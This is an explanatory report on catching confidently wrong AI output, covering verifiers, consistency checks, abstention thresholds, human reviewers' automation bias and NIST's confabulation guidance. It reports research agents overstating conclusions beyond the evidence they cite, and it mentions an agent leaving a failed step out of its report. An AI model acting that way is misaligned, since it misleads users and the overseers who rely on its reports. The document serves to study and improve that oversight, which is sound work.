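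A claim can go too far even when its citation supports it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) gives the example of a report which concluded that one image-generation method looked more promising than another. A paper the report cited contained a human evaluation in which the favoured method won, but also a standard test in which it lost.

To measure overstatement, the researchers had one agent search all the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion and another search for evidence that contradicted or limited it. A model then scored how far the conclusion overstated the combined evidence. In every test of every system, at least 22% of conclusions were materially overstated. The share was 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Because a model did the scoring, the ranking of the systems is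 more reliable than the exact percentages. A check that compares each claim only with its own citation would pass many of these conclusions, because some of the evidence supports them.

### Testing an answer claim by claim

One false detail can hide in an otherwise sound paragraph, so many systems split an answer into single factual claims and compare each with the source. A verifier, usually another language model, reads the source and the claim and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the source supports it. The system can then calculate a support score from the probabilities of those two words:

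support = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) tested this on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people have marked every passage that the source doesn't support. A first detector picked out 916 of 2,700 answers as suspicious, of which 740 were faulty. It missed another 203 faulty answers, which never reached the verifier. The verifier checked the suspicious answers claim by claim and flagged every claim with a support score below 0.5. It caught 85.8% of the unsupported claims, but only 40% of the claims it flagged were unsupported.

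The system also needs a way to handle a flagged claim, such as deleting, rewriting or replacing it. In one case, the source reported that a woman could face 15 years in prison, and the answer added that she was arrested on March 26, a date missing from the source. Deleting the claim removed the possible prison term along with the date, while rewriting it kept the part that was true. In another case, the system wrongly replaced an unsupported claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence from the source about its menu.

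Three models then judged the repaired answers. One was the Qwen model that had also served as the verifier, so the researchers added judges from two other families, Llama and Gemma. This table shows how many claims remained after each repair and what share of the 916 answers each judge still marked as faulty.

| Repair | Claims kept | Faulty, Qwen judge | Faulty, Llama judge | Faulty, Gemma judge |
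| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 94% | 91% | 99% |
| Delete the claim | 62% | 54% | 65% | 95% |
| Replace it with source text | 72% | 62% | 69% | 96% |
| Rewrite it | 79% | 65% | 71% | 98% |

People found errors in 81% of the original answers, fewer than any of the three judges did, so all three judges are too strict, the Gemma model most of all. All three rank the repairs in the same order, with deletion removing the most errors and the most content. Even by the most lenient judge's count, more than half of the answers still contained errors after repair. The repairs also changed 83.5% of the correct answers that had been flagged.

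Checking every claim can take little computation. Chen and colleagues found that small models scored claims as well as large language models or better, with less than a hundredth of the computation. The small models were trained only to test whether one text implies another. But no claim checker can detect what an answer leaves out. If the assistant writes that the warranty covers batteries for two years but omits the exception for water damage, every claim in the answer passes.

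### Asking the same question several times

When there is no document to compare an answer with, a system can compare the answer with the model's other attempts. Self-consistency checks put the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and measure how far the answers agree. Since a model may phrase the same answer in different ways, a method called semantic entropy first groups together the answers that mean the same thing, and then calculates

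H = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of the answers in group *i*. DeepSeek-V3's three attempts at Adam Kalai's birthday make three groups with a third of the answers each, so H is ln 3, or about 1.10, the highest possible value for three answers. Three identical dates would give 0. The system treats a high value as a warning.

This check fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model answered three times that the footballer Masahito Noto plays baseball. The entropy of those answers is 0, just as it would be if the model had answered correctly every time.

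In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 16 answers per question and separated the errors that a model repeated every time from those that varied. They scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones.

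Some of that gap exists by definition, because the researchers sorted the errors by agreement and semantic entropy measures agreement. Darshan and colleagues noticed the same circularity in their own results, where the gap was 0.35 to 0.46, so they kept their groups fixed and measured the variation between answers in two other ways. The gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. In their tests, errors on which at least two of the three answers agreed made up 16% to 77% of all errors, depending on the model.

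All of these were small or older models, and the share of errors that repeat across samples could be different in the best models of late 2026. There is some reason to expect it to be high. In the Qwen and Llama families, Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. If that pattern continues, sampling will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh and Shokri, 2026) concludes that existing detection methods detect consistency rather than correctness.

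A second model from a different developer helps catch wrong answers, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B repeated an error every time on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B did. Tan and colleagues trained a detector on a second model's internal activations as it read the first model's answers. On one set of repeated errors by Qwen2.5-7B, a detector that used only Llama 3.1 70B's activations scored 0.87, compared with 0.83 for one that used Qwen's own. A deployer who can't see a commercial model's activations could therefore run an open model alongside it. Naser found a similar advantage in checking citations. References that one model repeated for the same prompt were real 88.9% of the time, while those that at least three models named were real 95.6% of the time, so models can still agree on a false reference.

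### When to release an answer without review

These checks produce scores, and the deployer has to decide which score is good enough. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right, *r* the cost of having a person review it, and *L* the cost of an error that reaches the user. Releasing the answer costs (1 − *p*) × *L* on average. Reviewing it costs *r*, assuming that the reviewer catches every error. Releasing is therefore cheaper only when

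*p* > 1 − *r*/*L*

If a review costs $4 and a released error costs $200, the threshold is 1 − 4/200, or 98%.

Suppose the system reports 99% confidence. If it is right 99% of the time, each release costs $2 on average, which is $2 less than a review. If it is right only 90% of the time, each release costs $20 on average, five times the price of the $4 review skipped under the rule. The rule fails when the system is overconfident, which is when the deployer most needs it. An underconfident system does less damage because each unnecessary review wastes at most $4.

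So the deployer has to measure *p* on its own users' questions instead of taking it from the system's reported confidence.

If no reviewer is available, the system can abstain, and *r* becomes the loss from leaving the user without an answer. How well this works depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) scored the 2,700 RAGTruth answers by how closely their details matched the source text, and simulated withholding the worst-scoring half. Of the answers that remained, 76.0% had no unsupported content, compared with 65.1% of the full set. The system would have withheld about 620 answers with unsupported content and about 730 without any, and about 320 answers with unsupported content would still have reached users.

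### Thresholds with a guarantee

Statistics can replace some of the guesswork in setting a threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a method that works with any uncertainty score. The deployer lists candidate thresholds in advance, runs the model on a calibration set (a sample of questions with known answers), and marks each answer right or wrong. For each threshold, the deployer counts the errors among the answers that would have been released and calculates an upper bound on the true error rate, to allow for luck in the sample. The deployer then chooses the threshold that releases the most answers while keeping the bound below the target.

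The simplest bound, Hoeffding's, is

observed error rate + √(ln(1/γ) / 2*n*)

where *n* is the number of released answers in the sample and γ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. For the shop's target of 2% and γ = 0.05, this requires at least 3,745 released answers even if every one of them is right. An exact method, the Clopper–Pearson bound, needs only 149, though again without a single error. If no threshold meets the target, the method reports that the risk level is unattainable, which is also worth knowing before a launch.

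When many thresholds are tried, one may look good by luck. The proof corrects for this by dividing the accepted risk by the number of candidates. With ten candidates, γ falls to 0.005 and the number of answers needed rises from 149 to 263. The algorithm printed in the paper omits this correction and takes its thresholds from the calibration data, so anyone who copies it directly does not get the proven guarantee.

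Conformal filtering does something similar for the individual claims in an answer. For each calibration question, the deployer finds the lowest cut-off score at which all the remaining claims are true. With 99 questions and a target of 90%, the deployer sorts the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and uses the 90th. There is then at least a 90% chance that every remaining claim in the answer to a new question is true.

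Both guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning roughly that new questions come from the same mix as the calibration questions and that nothing else has changed. A shop breaks this assumption if it calibrates in spring and starts selling electric bicycles in summer, or if the developer updates the model after calibration. The guarantees are also averages over all questions, so a system with an overall error rate of 2% can still have an error rate of 10% on some rare type of question.

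Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee of conformal filtering failed when the test questions differed from the calibration questions, and when the researchers added misleading material (distractors). At strict targets, the filter often deleted the whole answer. The usual measure counts an empty answer as a success because it contains no false claims, so the paper also reports how many answers still have content after filtering. A deployer that sees a "95% factual" label should ask for that number too.

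### Adding the checks together

If every check misses something, it makes sense to use several. *A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management*, a pilot study in the Journal of Operational Risk, tested a combination of controls on 100 excerpts from public financial risk documents. The hallucination rate fell from 14.2% to 3.1%. If the controls had no effect, a drop this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

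This is encouraging evidence that structured controls can work, but the pilot can't show which controls reduced errors, because it only compared using all of them with using none. It also tested a single version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and newer models may make fewer errors without the controls and so benefit less from them. A 3.1% error rate is also still too high for some uses. With the costs in the example above, it means an average loss of $6.20 per answer, so the $4 review would still be worth paying for.

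Răduță and colleagues, who work at the software company FlowX.AI, make the much bolder claim that with their architecture, HALO, a hallucination "cannot reach the user unseen, unflagged, or uncorrected". They concede that a model will always make errors but argue that the system around it can enforce "zero hallucination". In six layers, HALO retrieves approved documents, restricts the model to fixed workflows, checks each output with several methods, abstains when the evidence is weak, logs every step, and monitors quality over time.

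The paper's argument rests on multiplying miss rates. If two checks each miss 15% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 2.25% of errors get past both. But if they miss the same errors, 15% still get through and the second check adds nothing. The paper warns that a language model acting as judge shares blind spots with the model it judges. HALO addresses this with a check that doesn't use a language model. It searches the source for each extracted value and tests whether the sums add up.

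That check suits forms and invoices. In the paper's example, the model reads a total of €1,234.56 as €1,243.56. The wrong figure has a valid format and a plausible size, so a language model might well accept it. But that figure doesn't appear next to "Total Due" in the document, so its score drops from 1.00 to 0.30. The check doesn't help if the document itself contains the wrong total.

The measured results are much weaker than the title suggests. The paper tests a simplified version of two parts of the system on RAGTruth, and none of the other layers. At its chosen threshold, the source-matching check caught 84% of the faulty answers, but most of its alarms were false. On summaries, it missed more than half of the faulty answers. The check's AUROC was 0.64, while a language model used as judge scored about 0.84 with either of the two models tested. Averaging the two scores gave slightly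 worse results than the judge alone, so the second layer added nothing in this test, though a better way of combining them might help, as the paper suggests.

The paper's case study of an insurer is openly hypothetical, and even in it the repaired agent still hallucinates at a rate of 8% and scores 0.88 for correctness, below its target of 0.90. The paper also acknowledges in its limitations section that some errors will still get through. "Zero hallucination" is therefore a slogan, and a buyer should ask the vendor for the residual error rate on the buyer's own documents.

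### Logs, versions and retests

Some errors will reach users, and the deployer then needs to find out how. HALO's logging layer records which passages the system retrieved, what prompt it sent, what the model returned and how each check scored the result. To be useful a year later, the log also needs the exact versions of the model, prompt and documents, and the thresholds in force at the time. The shop can then tell whether a wrong warranty answer came from an expired document, a bad search or a fabrication by the model, each of which needs a different repair. Without such a log, the shop can only rerun the question, and the answer may be different if the model has changed.

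Version records matter because a newer model isn't always better at a given task. In tests by Onweller and colleagues, cited pages supported 77% of the claims by Claude Opus 4.5 but only 54% of those by its successor, Opus 4.6. Naser found that the share of invented references fell from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% with Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% with Haiku 4.5. An update can also change what a confidence score means, which changes the meaning of every threshold the deployer has set.

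Where the developer allows it, a deployer can pin its system to one fixed version of the model, as the operational-risk pilot did. Developers eventually retire old versions, so this only postpones the retest. Răduță and colleagues describe a sensible two-stage routine. The deployer first runs the old and new versions on a "golden" dataset, a fixed collection of cases with known answers, and goes ahead only if the new version is better by more than chance would explain. It then sends perhaps 10% of live traffic to the new version and switches back automatically if quality drops. Nobody knows the right answers to live questions in advance, so this second stage relies on automatic scores, and an error that the checks can't detect won't trigger the switch. A person should therefore also look up the answers to a random sample of live questions.

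The golden dataset also has to be big enough. The one in HALO's insurance example has fifty cases. A new model that gets all fifty right could still have a true error rate of nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The shop with the $4 reviews can tolerate only 2%.

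## Do human reviewers catch confident errors?

The online shop's rule for when to pay for a $4 review assumes that the reviewer catches every error. Many organisations assume something similar when they rely on human review as their main safeguard. Researchers can test the assumption by deliberately including wrong answers in AI advice and counting how often people accept them.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies relevant to the chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients and staff. It separates being sceptical of an answer, verifying it and relying on it, because people can do one without the others. A customer might doubt a shop chatbot's answer about a warranty but act on it anyway because checking the 40-page warranty would take too long. All 18 studies examined whether people relied on the AI, but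 only six examined verification and only two examined scepticism. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how often people accept wrong answers than of why they do. Few of them involved a real organisation's chatbot.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Doctors should be good reviewers, since they know the subject and are used to questioning a diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual references. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's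 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors who saw only error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who saw flawed ones in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If the groups did equally well on the three cases where both saw sound advice, the 11.6-point overall gap in reasoning scores would be about 23 points on the other three.

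The paper attributes the gap to automation bias, but this may be only part of the explanation. The comparison group received correct advice rather than no advice. A doctor who spotted and ignored every planted error would still have had less help than that group, and might have scored lower for that reason alone.

Other research suggests that wrong advice actively misleads people. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals whose accuracy fell below baseline when the AI was wrong. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a trial with 111 novice medical students, including a group that received no AI explanations. Misleading explanations made students significantly less accurate, while correct ones did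 not significantly improve accuracy.

Experience helps, though less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had in fact simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. This is how often the radiologists rated a mammogram correctly:

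| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A product that was wrong on 30% of mammograms would be unlikely to reach a clinic, so these figures don't predict what happens there. But even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

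Doctors may also behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in working clinics that compared the notes doctors wrote with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, and the researchers found no significant differences in areas such as diagnosis, test ordering and treatment. This is decent evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot. It doesn't show that they would have caught a planted error, because the researchers only looked for a general shift in the notes.

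### Lay people and medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied errors the models produced on their own, not planted ones. They asked 1,298 people in the UK to assess medical scenarios as if they were at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would and mostly relied on web searches and their own knowledge.

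When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The groups were about equally good at choosing what to do next, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. Even so, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as users included one in their final answer.

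The users were also poor at filtering the models' suggestions. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. This was only slightly better than picking at random from the model's suggestions, which would have achieved about 34%.

All three models are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, which would fix part of the problem. But their users would have no more medical knowledge with which to reject a bad suggestion.

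### Longer answers are more convincing

People who can't judge the content of an answer may judge its style instead. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* with 301 people, who read models' answers to exam and trivia questions and estimated the chance that each was right. In one set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. Some participants saw around 100 words of reasoning, and others saw only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

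Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal probabilities did much better, at about 0.75 to 0.78, but the text didn't convey that information to readers.

Changing the wording of responses can convey some of the model's uncertainty. When the researchers selected responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability, so that "I am not sure" went with low-probability answers, people got better at estimating whether the model was correct. But their own answers to the exam questions became no more accurate. A reviewer who knows that an answer is doubtful still needs somewhere to look up the right one.

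Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effects of explanations and sources. They gave 308 people hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with AI answers that were correct half the time. This table shows the share of questions that people then answered correctly.

| The AI's reply contained | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
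| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. Sources helped both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Adding an explanation to an answer with sources raised accuracy by 6.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 when it was wrong, so it improves overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. Ordinary users of a system that accurate may therefore do better with explanations, but a reviewer, whose job is to catch wrong answers, would do better with only the sources.

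Explanations can expose an error when the reader can see what is wrong with them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people answered 30.3% of questions correctly when a wrong answer came with an explanation that contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when the explanation was consistent. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of radiology cases, found that seeing the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped physicians correct the model's errors. Physicians can often recognise a bad step in a diagnosis, but few people know the population of Brazil well enough to notice a wrong figure.

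### A citation that seems to fit

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how citations affect expert judgement. They asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, then showed them answers and citations from CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The doctors rated whether each citation supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

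CORA raised the doctors' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The risk was in 48 decisions where the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one citation seemed to support it.

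The numbers are small, and the supporting citations weren't randomly assigned. Doctors who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Still, the difference is large. In the systems that Onweller and colleagues tested, most cited pages were on the right topic, but many didn't support the claim. If other systems are similar, this situation will be common.

### Do warnings change behaviour?

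One simple safeguard is a warning under the answer that the AI can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the standard warning on 186 medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses in each of three cases, then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. They changed their choice 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

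This study is weaker evidence against warnings than its title implies. Without a warning, the students already rejected the advice about 85% of the time, so a warning had little to reduce. The cases were also deliberately ambiguous, so changing one's mind wasn't necessarily a mistake. The estimate is too uncertain to rule out that the warning halved the odds that a student changed their mind, or doubled them.

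Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, got a more favourable result on one of two tasks. They asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad, and then answered again. Some also saw a reminder to verify the information. On the logic questions, people who saw the reminder rejected bad advice 56% of the time, compared with 44% for those who didn't, and followed good advice 71% of the time, compared with 66%. The combined improvement was significant. The reminder produced no clear improvement on the bean estimates.

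Bo and colleagues also tried highlighting the words with the highest model uncertainty, and hinting at the answer instead of stating it. On the logic questions, both made people reject more bad advice, but people also seemed to follow less good advice. The changes may have made people more suspicious of all advice rather than better at telling good from bad.

No participant saw the reminder more than four times. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that its effect may fade through alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unnecessary. If a system is right 95% of the time, a warning under every answer is unnecessary in 95% of cases.

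Warnings about a particular answer look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of them. Half of the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average of three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

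The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure, but the light is the more likely cause because it pointed to specific cases. It works as a detector that reports its result to the reviewer, but a green light on a wrong answer could do as much harm as a convincing citation.

The wider literature fits this pattern. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed, while descriptions of where a system tends to fail improved error detection in three domains. The shop might tell its staff that the assistant often gets warranty exceptions wrong, so they at least know which answers to check.

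### What reviewers add to a detector

Suppose a system produces 10,000 answers, of which 500 are wrong. A detector flags 80% of the wrong answers (400) and 10% of the right ones (950), so reviewers see 1,350 answers. If they correct 60% of the errors they see (240), they miss 160, and the detector has missed another 100. The organisation releases 260 wrong answers, an error rate of 2.6% instead of 5%.

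The detector stays the same in every row of this table, and only the reviewers' catch rate changes.

| Reviewers' catch rate | Errors corrected | Wrong answers released | Residual error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 500 | 5.0% |
| 35% | 140 | 360 | 3.6% |
| 60% | 240 | 260 | 2.6% |
| 90% | 360 | 140 | 1.4% |
| 100% | 400 | 100 | 1.0% |

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors kept their right answer in 35% of cases where a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one, which matches the 35% row. If reviewers of this system did as badly, the organisation would lose more than 40% of the benefit it expected from a 60% catch rate.

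If the detector flags a share *d* of the errors and reviewers correct a share *r* of those, then

wrong answers released = 500 × (1 − *d* × *r*)

If the detector were perfect but reviewers still caught only 60% of errors, 200 wrong answers would be released, compared with 100 if the reviewers were perfect and the detector still caught 80%. Because the reviewers have the lower catch rate in this example, raising it by one percentage point prevents more errors than raising the detector's by the same amount.

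The table does not include errors that reviewers introduce. If they wrongly change 5% of the 950 right answers in their queue, they add about 48 errors, and the residual rate rises from 2.6% to about 3.1%.

The detector also makes the reviewers' job more interesting, because about 30% of the answers in their queue are wrong, compared with 5% of all answers. But if a better model makes only 50 errors in 10,000 answers and the detector works as before, the queue contains 40 wrong answers and 995 right ones, or about one error in 26. People are bad at finding rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) that people who searched cluttered images for tools missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Checking text is a different task, but reviewers probably also miss a larger share of errors when errors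 are rare.

### Making review more than a signature

A reviewer who records a judgement before seeing the AI's answer has something to compare it with. Bo and colleagues argue that experiments that skip this step can produce artificially high over-reliance. The evidence that answering first protects reviewers is mixed. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, all the doctors answered first but still usually gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, cites a trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

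Judging first produces a useful record. Chanda and colleagues could count corrections and harmful changes only because the doctors had recorded their own judgments first. This is harder with a long report, since the reviewer can't write a rival version. But someone checking Deloitte's summary of a court case could have read the court's orders and noted what the judge decided before reading the summary.

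In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. The people who opened sources may have been more careful anyway, so opening them may not explain the whole difference. Even these people got most of the questions wrong when the AI was wrong, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

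An organisation can make this step harder to skip by requiring reviewers to paste in the source sentence that supports each important claim. These experiments didn't test that rule, but nobody could have followed it for the invented book cited in Deloitte's report.

An organisation can find out which errors its reviewers catch by seeding the queue with known errors. Airport security does this with software that adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that measuring over-reliance should become central to how organisations deploy language models, and seeding is a direct way to measure it.

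Using more seeds gives a more precise estimate of the reviewers' catch rate. If they catch 30 of 50 seeds, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. In the example above, that interval puts the residual error rate between 2.1% and 3.2%. If they catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to about 2.3% to 2.9%.

Seeds should also resemble the system's real errors, because absurd ones will make the reviewers look better than they are. Past errors that slipped through are a good source. The software must remove every seed before release, or the test itself will send wrong answers to users. Someone should also check a random sample of unflagged answers, because seeds in the reviewers' queue don't measure how many errors the detector missed. In the example, 100 of the 8,650 unflagged answers are wrong, so a sample of 300 would contain three or four errors on average.

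Limiting the workload matters because checking takes time. People in Kim and colleagues' experiment spent about 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. At those speeds, 1,350 reviews take about 47 hours with sources and 24 hours without. If an organisation budgets only 24 hours, its reviewers won't have time to open the sources, even if its policy requires them to. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also cites evidence that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check.

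Sending reviewers fewer answers can reduce the number of wrong answers released. If a stricter threshold makes the detector flag only 70% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, the queue shrinks from 1,350 to 825. If the extra time per answer then raises the reviewers' catch rate from 60% to 75%, the organisation releases about 238 wrong answers instead of 260. The organisation could use seeded errors to test whether the catch rate rises that much. More time doesn't guarantee a higher catch rate, since the doctors in the Pakistani trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and the planted errors still lowered their scores.

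Reviewers also need the authority to stop the system, though the argument for this is practical and none of these experiments tested it. If an expired warranty document produces the same wrong answer every day, correcting each answer leaves the cause in place. A reviewer who notices the pattern should be able to switch off warranty questions until someone replaces the document. A reviewer who finds one invented source in a report has good reason to suspect others, but can't act on that suspicion without the power to delay publication. It helps to agree in advance on what triggers a shutdown, such as reviewers catching fewer than half of the planted errors, so that nobody has to argue for one under deadline pressure.

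### Who takes the blame?

Some critics think human oversight makes matters worse. Ben Green examined 41 oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies require. As a result, he argued, the policies give false reassurance and lend legitimacy to systems that governments shouldn't be using. His concern applies to any rule that requires oversight without evidence that it works. Lawmakers still rely on human oversight, as in the EU's AI Act.

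In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that after an accident involving an automated system, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This can happen even when the operator had little control over the system. In the example of 10,000 answers, the reviewers miss 160 errors. If one of those errors harms a customer, the log records who approved the answer, but probably not who decided that each review should take a minute.

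*AI Consilium* cites a trial by Goh and colleagues, which found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. A later trial by Everett and colleagues did find an improvement, but doctors working with the AI didn't clearly outperform the AI alone. If a model is right more often than its reviewer, a reviewer who overrules it on instinct will often replace a right answer with a wrong one. Reviewers are more useful when they can consult something the model didn't have, such as the original document or the customer's file.

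These objections are strong against a reviewer who only signs off on answers, but weaker against a review that the organisation measures and funds properly. Chanda and colleagues' doctors corrected nearly five times as many answers as they spoiled, and the traffic-light trial suggests that a better design can help people cope with planted errors. Green himself wants agencies to show that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. A seeded catch rate can provide that evidence, but it may also show that the review isn't good enough. If a 1% residual error rate is too high for the task, even perfect reviewers can't make the system in the example acceptable, because the detector never sends them the other 100 errors.

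Measurement can also protect reviewers. If the organisation records each reviewer's workload, time allowed per answer and catch rate on seeded errors, an investigator can tell a careless reviewer from a careful one who had 60 seconds to check a 40-page warranty.

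## What does NIST tell organisations to do?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, publishes a list of measures organisations can take against confidently wrong outputs. NIST develops measurements and standards, but it doesn't regulate AI and can't punish anyone for ignoring its advice.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, covers AI of every kind. Its use is voluntary, according to NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework divides risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets its policies and decides who does what. Under Map, it works out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests for those risks, and under Manage, it decides what to do about them. For the online shop's assistant, mapping would include noticing that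 customers will ask about warranties, and measuring would include finding out how often the answers are wrong.

In July 2024 NIST added a companion document for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known as the Generative AI Profile or NIST AI 600-1. It lists 12 risks, from help with chemical weapons to copyright infringement, and confabulation is second on the list. Most of the rest is tables of suggested actions, each with an identifier and tags for the risks it addresses.

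### What NIST means by confabulation

NIST defines confabulation as producing "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. At least one certification scheme has since adopted almost the same wording. NIST's longer description also includes outputs that depart from the prompt or other input, and outputs that contradict what the system wrote earlier in the conversation. The term therefore covers a summary that reverses an article's meaning and an invented birthday. It fits less well when an agent leaves a failed step out of its report, because every sentence in the report may still be true.

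NIST calls confabulations "a natural result of the way generative models are designed", since predicting the next word can produce inaccurate text as well as accurate text. This matches part of the explanation by Kalai and colleagues, and NIST's reference list includes the earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala. Kalai and colleagues also argue that benchmarks reward guessing, but that explanation appeared a year after NIST's profile. The effect of benchmarks matters to buyers, because someone who thinks confabulation is simply natural may not ask whether another developer's model more often declines to answer instead of guessing.

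In the public draft of April 2024, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), NIST wrote that confabulations resulted from training language models to predict the next word, rather than from an inherent flaw in the models. The agency dropped this from the final version, perhaps because learning to predict text is what makes something a language model.

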